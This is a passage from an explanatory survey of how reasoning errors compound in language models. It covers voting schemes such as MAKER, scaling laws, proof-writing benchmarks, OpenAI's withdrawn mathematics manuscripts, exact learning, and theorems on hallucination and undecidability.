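Allowing for repair changes the arithmetic much more. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of getting back on track at each step. Suppose an argument goes off track with probability 0.001 per step and gets back on with probability 0.1. The chance of being on track then settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.001), or about 99%, however long the argument continues. Without repair, the chance after 10,000 steps would be under 0.01%. Miranda proposes measuring which pattern real systems follow, particularly those that use a proof checker to detect their errors, but reports no results.

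Language models can sometimes recover without a checker. In the running-total experiment, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. But their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, so they seem to have avoided the old errors rather than corrected them. Deleting the history helped models that didn't write out their reasoning. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

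A model may make errors that it can recognise. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on 15 kinds of task, including writing proofs, checking them and filling in missing steps. Most of the tasks use a simple proof language whose rules fit into a short prompt. A program checks each proof, ignores minor notation errors and finds the first mistake in the reasoning.

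Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs containing a false inference that the same models rejected when shown it by itself. Even the best models did this. Rechecking each step could therefore, in principle, catch many errors. But it is hard to know when to recheck, and many of the models were overconfident about their answers when filling gaps in proofs.

The study also shows that a model can do well on a test of final answers and still write poor proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition that asks only for numerical answers, but it scored 6% on one of the harder proof-writing tasks, where the related model o3 scored 22%. Scores on an easier proof-writing task ranged from 35% for GPT-4.1 to 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that leading models were often good at planning a proof but unreliable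 at carrying out the steps.

### What voting can and can't remove

A simple way to catch random errors is to ask the same question several times. Suppose each of three tries has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the majority decides. At least two tries must be wrong for the majority to be wrong, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. Voting has made errors more than 30 times rarer.

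If the 1% comes from a misconception shared by all three tries, they will all make the same error and voting won't remove it. Real errors are likely to be a mixture of random and shared ones. If 0.9 percentage points are random and 0.1 come from a shared misconception, three votes reduce the total to about 0.12%, and more votes cannot bring it below 0.1%.

A model's repeated attempts at a problem can share the same error. Zheng and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 five tries at each equality question and counted the question as solved if any try was right, but the error rate stayed high on the hardest problems. Zhou and Li found another case after they redesigned their system so that the model only chose the operations, while ordinary software did the arithmetic and wrote the proof. The new system solved 117 of the 218 problems. In all 101 failures the first mistake was in the last step, and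 in 55 of them the model gave its wrong choice a probability of at least 90%. The model made these mistakes because it received each intermediate result one step late. Once it received the current result, it solved 191 problems. Taking more votes before this fix would mostly have repeated the same confident mistake.

### A million steps without an error

The most impressive use of voting is MAKER, a system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

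MAKER makes a separate call to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call includes only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then uses that answer to set up the next call. It also discards any response that is very long or in the wrong format, because these are signs of faulty reasoning. About 10% of responses longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

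If there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability that the right one wins by k votes is

(1 − e)^k / ((1 − e)^k + e^k).

The chance of the wrong answer winning is therefore roughly e^k when e is small. With e = 0.001, taking a single answer per move would give practically no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise that chance to about 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

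Voting at every step matters because it can remove a mistake before later steps build on it. Sinha and colleagues instead had models vote on the total for a whole list of words, and found only a marginal improvement. When an answer takes hundreds of steps, most tries may contain a mistake somewhere, which leaves few correct answers to vote for.

The errors in MAKER were not completely independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. In the full task, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if the errors were independent, especially when long or badly formatted responses counted. One move took 18 rounds of voting. The voting would have failed if, at even one move, the model had been more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one.

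The task also suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps in advance, and each step had exactly one right answer, so the votes were easy to compare. Finding a proof has none of these advantages, because the prover must discover which steps to take and two good attempts may take different routes. Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of execution and leave insight for future work, though they report promising early results from a version that divides up multiplication problems by itself. Still, MAKER shows that a system can complete a million steps without error even when its underlying model makes mistakes.

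### How human proofs survive the same arithmetic

The compounding formula also applies to people. Avigad, a philosopher and logician at Carnegie Mellon University, considers a person who has a 1% chance of misjudging each step of a formal proof. The chance of judging every step correctly is about 37% for a hundred steps and below 2% for four hundred. A formal proof of even a simple result in number theory can take thousands of steps. But mathematicians get many long proofs right, so the formula must leave out something about how they work. This weakens LeCun's argument, since the same calculation would count against any fallible reasoner.

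Avigad's explanation is that mathematical proofs are structured. Mathematicians divide a proof into lemmas, smaller results that they can check separately, and a reader who knows what a lemma states can use it without remembering its proof. If a lemma is wrong, its author can often repair it without changing the rest of the argument. Readers can also compare a new proof with a familiar one and concentrate on the places where they differ.

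Mathematicians also make their errors easier to find. They tend to state a lemma as generally as possible, even when the proof needs only a special case. The general version is more likely to be false, but also easier to test with a counterexample. Avigad recalls a talk in which the mathematician Jonathan Borwein showed a computer calculation that gave a negative answer for a sum with no negative terms. Borwein regarded such an obvious mistake as a good feature, because nobody would believe the answer.

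Finally, there is often more than one way to reach a result. If three independent routes each have a 25% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 64. The arithmetic is the same as for voting, but routes that use different ideas are less likely to share a mistake than three answers from the same model.

Avigad offers these observations in defence of the view that an ordinary proof is correct only if a formal one exists. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, replies that they do not undermine the position of those who reject that view. Avigad and his critics disagree about what makes a proof correct, and his account of how mathematicians catch their mistakes could be true whichever side is right.

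A language model can use many of the same methods, such as dividing a proof into lemmas, testing them on examples and looking for a second route to the conclusion. But it is less likely to make the kind of mistake that Borwein welcomed, because pattern completion tends to make even wrong steps look right.

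## What more scale does to the error rate

To have a 99% chance of completing a thousand-step argument without error, a model can get no more than about one step in 100,000 wrong. Larger models and better training have cut error rates for years. Whether they can reach that rate depends on how much scale each further reduction takes and which errors scale removes.

### What developers scale

Developers can scale up a language model by adding parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), training on more text, and doing more reinforcement learning (training by reward). After training, developers or users can apply more computation to each answer by letting the model write longer reasoning or by comparing several attempts.

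A larger network trained on more text picks up rarer patterns, so it relies less on crude shortcuts. Reinforcement learning makes successful lines of reasoning more likely, but it requires problems with checkable answers. Extra computation per answer, such as voting among several answers, mostly helps with mistakes that the model makes only on some tries. Fixing mistakes that occur on every try requires a better model or a different kind of check.

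### The price of another digit

Researchers usually describe the returns to training with a power law. If E is the error rate and C is the amount of computation,

E = k × C^(−a),

where k and a are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. To make E ten times smaller, C^a has to become ten times larger, so C has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/a).

| Exponent a | Computation for a tenfold cut in errors | Computation to go from 1% to 0.001% |
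|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1 million times |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 1 trillion times |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^30 times |

A power law has no floor, so enough computation would bring the error rate as low as anyone liked. Whether real models have a permanent floor is a separate, theoretical question. But each tenfold reduction in the error rate multiplies the computation required by the same factor. That factor is 100 with an exponent of 0.5 and 10 billion with an exponent of 0.1, which is hopeless unless something else changes.

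The price of computation changes over time. If it fell tenfold every year, a fixed budget would buy 100 times as much computation after two years and ten billion times as much after ten. Better methods also help, but how much depends on which constant they improve. A method that makes computation ten times as effective lowers k, which cuts errors by 68% when a is 0.5 but by only 21% when a is 0.1. A method that raises a helps far more in the long run, because it reduces the computation needed for every later tenfold cut in errors.

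### What the measured exponents describe

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known exponents in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found about 0.076 for the number of parameters, 0.095 for the amount of training text and 0.050 for computation. If reasoning errors fell with an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold cut would take 10^20 times the computation.

But Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, which is different from the error rate. The loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the reported figure is the average over the text. Much of the loss doesn't come from mistakes. After "she bought a", the next word could be "coat" or "car", and even a model with perfect logic couldn't know which. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind allowed for this with a formula in which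 loss falls towards a constant, about 1.69, instead of zero. With that constant separated out, their exponents were much higher than Kaplan's, at about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for training text.

Neither set of exponents measures how fast logical errors fall. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether an argument is valid, and a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 90% to 99.9%. Sampling errors at that point become a hundred times rarer, but the average loss falls by only about 0.0001. A model may also lower its loss by getting better at guessing names and dates, without reasoning any better. Researchers would have to estimate exponents for reasoning from tests of reasoning.

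### Better answers, few sound proofs

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on 200 new problems written by medallists of International Mathematical Olympiad standard. In some problems, the model must find the best constant in an inequality. An easy example is finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive a and b, where the answer is 2. In other problems, the model must decide which of two expressions is larger.

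An AI judge compared each final answer with the correct one. Four more judges read the reasoning, each looking for one kind of fault: a general conclusion drawn from a few numerical examples, a missing step, a rounded number where the proof needed an exact one, or an arithmetic mistake. A solution counted as fully correct only if it passed all five.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and sound reasoning |
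|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42.0% | 2.5% |
| Grok 3 | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

Of the models here, the two Qwen models come closest to testing the effect of size alone. The larger one has about ten times as many parameters and gave more correct answers, but five of its 200 solutions were fully correct, compared with six for the smaller one. Sheng and colleagues found the same pattern across the models they tested. Answer accuracy improved steadily with size, while the rate of fully correct solutions levelled off.

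The Qwen results imply an exponent of about 0.05 for correct answers. Two models are far too few to establish a scaling law, but if that exponent held, making wrong answers ten times rarer would again take 10^20 times as many parameters.

The rest of the table gives reason not to extrapolate in that way, because much of the difference between models came from something other than parameter count. Grok 3 mini, a reasoning model, gave more correct answers than the general-purpose Grok 3. OpenAI's o3 produced more than twice as many fully correct solutions as its earlier model o1, although it gave fewer correct answers.

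Longer reasoning helped some models, up to a point. Sheng and colleagues first limited reasoning models to 10,000 tokens. With a higher limit, o3's score for complete solutions rose to about 31% and then stopped rising, while o1's stayed at 8% whether it had 5,000 tokens or 40,000. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to criticise and revise its own work raised its score from 43% to 48% on a sample of 40 problems, a gain of about two problems.

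Models plausibly do better on answers than on proofs because they can often find the right constant by trying a few numbers. If training rewards only the final answer, this earns the same reward as a proof. The judges found unjustified generalisation from examples in about 60% of solutions on average, and missing steps in 85%.

The flat curve may hide a modest improvement, which would be hard to see when nearly every model scores below 10%. The judges were also fallible. The one for arithmetic agreed with human markers only 71% of the time, though the other three judges of reasoning agreed at least 91% of the time. The study is good evidence that models in 2025 often had the right answer without a sound argument for it, but weaker evidence about how fast that was changing.

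### A stall, and what ended it

Performance on simple deduction also stopped improving for a while. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test in which a program generates true-or-false questions. In a typical question, the model is told that every mammal is an animal, every cat is a mammal and Whiskers is a cat, and must decide whether Whiskers is an animal. The early models they tested were already quite good at producing individual valid steps, even about invented categories.

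*Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) compared the best models of December 2023 with those of August 2024 on a harder version, which included irrelevant statements and rules that are false in the real world. Without special instructions, GPT-4 usually replied with just "True" or "False" and was right 83% of the time. Its successor, GPT-4o, wrote about 300 tokens and was right 93% of the time.

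But GPT-4 did just as well as GPT-4o when it was told to reason step by step and shown a worked example. When McGinness and Baumgartner taught the models strategies that automated provers use, such as working backwards from the question, no 2024 model did significantly better than GPT-4 either. They concluded that developers had mostly taught the newer models to write out their reasoning unprompted, and that the underlying ability had stopped improving.

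McGinness and Baumgartner's follow-up, *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025), added models from June 2025 that developers had trained to reason at length before answering. Accuracy, which had stalled, improved again with these models. OpenAI's o3 was right 96.7% of the time without special instructions, and it got all 289 questions right with a worked example. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes with two prover strategies, one tested on 278 questions and the other on 271. DeepSeek R1's accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 97%.

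On plain questions, the error rate of the leading OpenAI model fell from 17% to about 3% in eighteen months. Parameter count alone can't explain such gains. Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, answered plain questions correctly only 73% of the time, writing fewer than 90 tokens on average.

But these questions take at most three steps, and a few hundred of them are too few to detect a small error rate. A model that is wrong 0.3% of the time would still have a 42% chance of getting 289 in a row right.

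McGinness and Baumgartner also reached the same accuracy with less computation. They had language models with fewer than 15 billion parameters translate each question into logical formulas, which they passed to Z3, an automated solver. The results were near-perfect and took roughly a fifth of the computation that DeepSeek R1 used. Z3 solved each problem in one to ten milliseconds. McGinness and Baumgartner call the problems toy examples that a solver handles very easily, so the saving in computation may not carry over to harder reasoning.

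### Easy questions, again and again

A prover that can check a simple proof once can check it every time. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models are similarly reliable. They compared successive models from three families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The larger and more heavily trained models got more questions right, but they also declined to answer less often and gave wrong answers to some questions that the other models had declined. Users could not count on the models to avoid mistakes at any level of difficulty, even on easy questions.

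Those models are now several generations old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and given four tries, they could solve every family of question variants. When they had to answer every variant correctly on every try, their average score fell to 85.8%. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Some weaker models did much worse. One could solve nearly everything in four tries but was consistently right on only 18.6% of the families.

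Part of the drop is ordinary compounding. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gives four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. The test also provides evidence about the kind of error. The best models could solve every family but sometimes didn't, and voting or rechecking might remove such mistakes.

The scores probably understate how well models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure look absurd to an ordinary person.

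Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so most of the remaining mistakes aren't logical ones either. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. If the same share held for a model that was wrong 3% of the time, its other mistakes would still make up about 0.8% of its answers, far more than one in 100,000. The category closest to a prover's work, manipulating symbols strictly by rule, has only eight of the 136 families, too few to measure a rate that low.

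### 722 manuscripts and a wrong sign

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These research proofs are much harder than a question about Whiskers, and mathematicians had good reason to check them for mistakes.

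When OpenAI released 722 AI math manuscripts, the accompanying notes warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). It also revised 14 others, but these shouldn't all be counted as failures, since a revision can be anything from a corrected misprint to a repaired proof. On November 12, Xena still put the number of withdrawals at three.

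Three manuscripts out of 722 is 0.4%. The true share of flawed manuscripts can only be higher, unless the withdrawals were a mistake, because that figure includes only errors somebody has found. Suppose that specialists had closely checked a tenth of the collection by November and caught four out of five of the errors there. There would then be about twelve errors in the whole collection for each one they found. A mistake found within a day is also unlikely to be the subtlest one.

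The three withdrawals count as one failure, though, when estimating how often the model goes wrong, because the model made one sign error that carried over into two other manuscripts. If fifty manuscripts had used the same construction, OpenAI would have had to withdraw all of them, even though the model would still have made only one error. The number of withdrawals is better evidence of how far an error can spread when results build on one another.

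The withdrawal rate depends on OpenAI's selection of results as well as on the model. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the 372 in the release are about 9% of them. On the rest, the model may have reported that it had no proof, or it may have written bad proofs that a person or a program filtered out. Suppose it wrote wrong proofs for 1,000 of the problems and a filter caught 99% of them. The remaining ten would make up less than 3% of the published results, although the model had been wrong on a quarter of the problems. Someone using the same model without the selection could therefore see many more errors.

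### Did Lean make the difference?

None of the withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, while many of the others did. This looks like a natural experiment on the value of formal proof, where circumstances have split similar cases into two groups that researchers can compare.

The size of the groups depends on who counted and when. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported on October 8 that 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%, had been checked in Lean. In November Xena said around 45%, or about 325, had Lean code, and also gave a figure of 290 theorems. OpenAI had promised to add Lean files as it obtained them, so some of the increase is probably real.

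The counts also measure different things. Actu Alt Plus counted manuscripts "verified" in Lean, while Xena counted those with any Lean code, including about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. Several manuscripts can address the same theorem, which may be why Xena counts fewer theorems than manuscripts. The 162 may even have originally been a count of problems, since 162 out of 372 is 44%, very close to Xena's share.

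Whichever of these counts is used, the comparison provides almost no evidence about Lean. If 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, a single error placed at random would fall among them 55% of the time, or 78% of the time using the October figure. Someone who mistook the withdrawals for three independent errors would calculate the chance of all three falling among those manuscripts as 0.55³, or about 17%, and might see a pattern.

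The two groups probably also differ in subject matter. One of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes, which are connected with the Hodge conjecture in algebraic geometry. Lean's main library still lacks some definitions in that area, and Xena describes an attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 extra lines of code. Manuscripts without Lean code may therefore come mostly from fields where proofs are hard to formalise, and perhaps also hard for people to check. Errors are still likely to be fewer where a complete Lean proof exists, because a working kernel would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign.

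## Whether learning from examples can reach zero errors

Error rates could keep falling for years and still approach a floor above zero that scaling can't remove. Researchers have offered several arguments for such a floor. Some apply to anything that learns from random examples, some only to one way of training, and a few also to theorem provers.

### Right on average and right every time

Training makes a language model's errors rare on average. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that a low average error is the wrong goal for deduction and that developers should aim for exact learning instead. Under this standard, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, a learner must end up right on every possible input.

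Let the loss ℓ(x) be 1 if a model answers problem x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and suppose that problems arrive at random from some distribution D. Statistical learning, the usual approach, tries to minimise the average loss:

L_D = the expected value of ℓ(x) when x comes from D.

Exact learning tries to minimise the worst-case loss:

L* = the largest value of ℓ(x) over all possible x.

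L_D is an ordinary error rate. L* is 0 if the model is right on every problem and 1 if it gets even one wrong. A model with L* = 0 therefore stays accurate under distribution shift, when the problems it is given in use differ from those it trained on.

An example from György and colleagues shows how much a model's average error and worst-case loss can differ. A model receives two whole numbers, each with 20 binary digits, and must say whether the left one is at least as large as the right one. Suppose it has learned "larger than" instead. The two rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens in one random pair out of 1,048,576. The model's average error is therefore below one in a million, about ten times lower than a thousand-step argument requires. But it is wrong about every pair of equal numbers, so its worst-case loss is 1. Someone who used it to check whether payments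 covered bills would get mostly wrong answers, because the two amounts are usually the same.

Adding random examples is a slow way to eliminate errors. György and colleagues prove that no learning method can reliably distinguish two rules using fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, where p is the probability that the rules disagree on a random input. With fewer examples, any method will fail at least a quarter of the time for at least one of the two rules. In the example, 1/(2p) is 524,288. Even that many examples have a 61% chance of including no pair of equal numbers. In that case, the training data are the same under both rules, so whatever the learner concludes would be wrong under one of them. With 40 digits per number, the threshold rises to about 550 billion examples.

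A learner could avoid this problem by favouring the right rule from the start, but many standard networks don't, because their training treats the inputs alike and the labels "yes" and "no" alike. Swapping the two numbers and reversing the answer turns "at least as large as" into "larger than", so such a network learns either rule just as readily. György and colleagues report a similar result for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

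The theorem assumes that the learner sees only random examples with their answers. Language models are also trained on textbooks, where one sentence explaining that "at least as large" includes equality covers a case that half a million random pairs may leave out. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on random examples, but a weaker one against learning in general.

### Proposed remedies

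György and colleagues think exact learning is possible, and most of their suggestions involve giving the learner better information, such as carefully chosen examples. They prove that a simple classifier that draws its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side can always learn exactly from 2d + 2 well-chosen examples, where d is the number of binary digits in the input. That is 82 examples for the two 20-digit numbers. But the right choice of examples depends on the learner, and they expect that a neural network would do very poorly with so few.

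A teacher can also respond to the learner's mistakes. In one of Angluin's schemes, the learner proposes a rule and the teacher replies with a counterexample if there is one. A learner that proposed "larger than" would immediately receive a pair of equal numbers, the only kind of counterexample.

Developers could also build known regularities into the network, train it on worked steps as well as answers, or train a second model to reject bad solutions. György and colleagues want tests that search for failures, since a model can do well on one fixed benchmark and badly on another.

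Ordinary training can even undo an exact solution. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, who started with a transformer whose parameters solved a type of logic problem perfectly. Training it to predict the next token on examples of that problem could cause it to make errors.

They also consider the objection that current methods are working, and accept that these methods might gradually remove the embarrassing mistakes until models are logically coherent for practical purposes. They reply that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could lead to a catastrophe. That is a reason to want exactness, but it doesn't show that statistical training can't make errors rare enough for most uses.

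### The paradox of learning to reason

Van den Broeck also worked on an earlier and better-known experiment, reported in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022). It tested BERT, a transformer that here read a whole problem and answered "true" or "false" without writing anything out. Each problem listed facts, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "if smart, then evil", and asked whether another statement followed. A problem's depth is the number of rules that must be chained together, which ranged from zero to six.

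Zhang and colleagues showed that BERT was large enough for the task by working out by hand a set of parameters with which it solved every problem, with each layer carrying out one step of the deduction. They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples to see whether it would find such a solution.

The examples came from two methods. The rule-priority method picks facts and rules at random, then derives what follows. The label-priority method first sets which statements will be true, then picks random rules that fit. Both methods can produce every problem in the class, but in different proportions. Guessing would be right about half the time.

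| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy at depth 0 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 54.2% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.6% |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1% | 80.3% | 55.2% |

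The rules of logic were the same in every test, so a network that had learned them would have done equally well on every test. Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERT had learned statistical clues instead. One clue was the number of rules in a problem. In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for about 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. The same clue appears in almost any natural collection of such problems, because an extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer.

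When Zhang and colleagues balanced the data so that the number of rules mostly stopped predicting the answer, accuracy on the deepest label-priority problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. But countless other clues like this exist, and combinations of them predict the answer better than any one alone. Balancing just one combination of three clues would have required generating at least 56 times as many examples.

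György and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that wrote out its reasoning, applying one rule at a time and adding each new fact to a list. After training only on rule-priority problems, it got 100% of those right in testing and 99.9% of the label-priority problems, where the 2022 network had dropped to near-guessing. The new problems were somewhat smaller, with at most 40 rules instead of 120. Still, much of the paradox apparently came from making the network do every step at once. Larger models that reason in writing, such as OpenAI's o3, are also very accurate on short deductions.

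György and colleagues still call their network's result inexact, which it is by their standard. An error rate of 0.1% is also a hundred times too high for a reliable thousand-step argument.

### What the hallucination theorems assume

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Several papers prove that hallucinations are in some sense unavoidable, and people often cite these papers as proof that models can never be reliable.

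In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use diagonalisation, which Georg Cantor invented to compare the sizes of infinite sets. They list all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and all possible questions. They then define the "truth" so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A refinement makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

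The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers so that they contradict the models. If question 7 is "what is 2 + 2?" and model 7 says "4", then the correct answer in the proof's imaginary world is something else. This shows only that no model can be right in every imaginable world, though Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world either. The rules of logic are the same whatever a model says, so the theorem leaves open whether a model could get all of logic right.

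The construction also works against theorem provers. A prover that stops after an hour gives some output for every input, so it can go on the list like any model. Since the definition allows only one correct output per question, a timeout counts as a hallucination unless the made-up correct answer happens to be "timeout". The theorem applies to Lean and a chatbot in the same way, so it can't explain why one is more reliable than the other.

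A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer. Suppose people ask about the number 1 half the time, the number 2 a quarter of the time, the number 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model is wrong about every number above 20, it will give a wrong answer less than once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough correct training data, the probability of an error can be as close to zero as anyone likes, even for the truths that Xu and colleagues construct.

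Their proof uses a program that memorises questions and answers, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. An alphabet of 27 characters gives about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of length 20, so nobody could train a model this way. The proof also assumes that the questions a model is asked come from the same distribution as those in its training data. It shows that diagonalisation sets no minimum error rate, but gives no reason to think real models will approach zero errors.

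### Facts that follow no rule

A different kind of theorem does give a minimum rate, but for facts that nobody could work out. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch. They assume that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that it produces each kind of statement as often as the kind occurs in real text. They then prove that, with high probability,

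hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in training − miscalibration − small corrections.

Counting the facts that appear only once in a text helps estimate how often new ones will appear, a method that goes back to Turing. If 20% of the birthdays mentioned in a large sample of text occur only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in the next sample will be new. A model that imitates text faithfully will therefore state an unfamiliar birthday about 20% of the time, and it will nearly always get that birthday wrong because it has no way of knowing the date. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the resulting bound on errors becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough, although a version with an extra assumption avoids the problem.

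Logic is systematic rather than arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no statistical reason" for models to err on systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523. A learner can find the rule behind such facts and apply it to numbers it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala also warn against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the analysis to errors of every kind. A model's own probabilities can be used to sort an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If the model is calibrated and there are many more possible errors than valid responses, it writes errors at least about twice as often as it missorts statements. Such a model that missorts 1% of statements will write errors at least about 2% of the time. The formula sets no minimum for the missorting rate, so both rates could be tiny when there is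 a learnable rule.

A model becomes calibrated in the first stage of training, when it learns to imitate text, and later training can change that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't apply to this system because it doesn't imitate ordinary text. A language model can escape the bound in the same way if it learns to abstain when it would otherwise invent a fact.

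### Questions that no program can always answer

Some types of question have a definite answer in every case, but no program can answer every case correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* includes a short proof that any model that must answer "stops" or "runs forever" will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only a finite number, a finite table could correct those errors, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

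The proof assumes that the system must always answer. Turing described the trade-off between giving no answer and giving a wrong one in 1947. A system that is allowed to give no answer can avoid errors when asked whether a program stops. It can run the program for a million steps, answer "stops" if it has stopped, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

Theorem provers do the same when they report a timeout. Xu and colleagues list logical consequence in first-order logic among the problems that no model can always decide, and no prover can always decide it either. No general method can distinguish a search that will never end from one that needs more time. Undecidability therefore makes a prover with a time limit incomplete but does not affect its soundness.

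Time limits have a similar effect on problems that programs can solve in principle. Deciding what follows in propositional logic, which has only "and", "or", "not" and "if", seems to require exponential time in the worst case. If it does, a model that must answer quickly will sometimes be wrong, and a prover with the same deadline will sometimes time out. These limits don't prevent a language model from being as sound as a prover, as long as it gives no answer when it hasn't found a valid argument.

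### What a network can compute in one pass

Some errors happen because a model's design can't carry out the necessary computation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a simple example from the 1980s and 1990s, when many language models predicted each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so such a model makes the same prediction for both. If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from.

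Transformers can look at the whole text, but they have a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all parts of the text in parallel, so a network with 100 layers does 100 rounds of computation for each token, whether the problem contains ten facts or ten thousand. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what this rules out. If transformers don't write out intermediate steps, nearly all the standard mathematical models of them can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, if the number of components grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.

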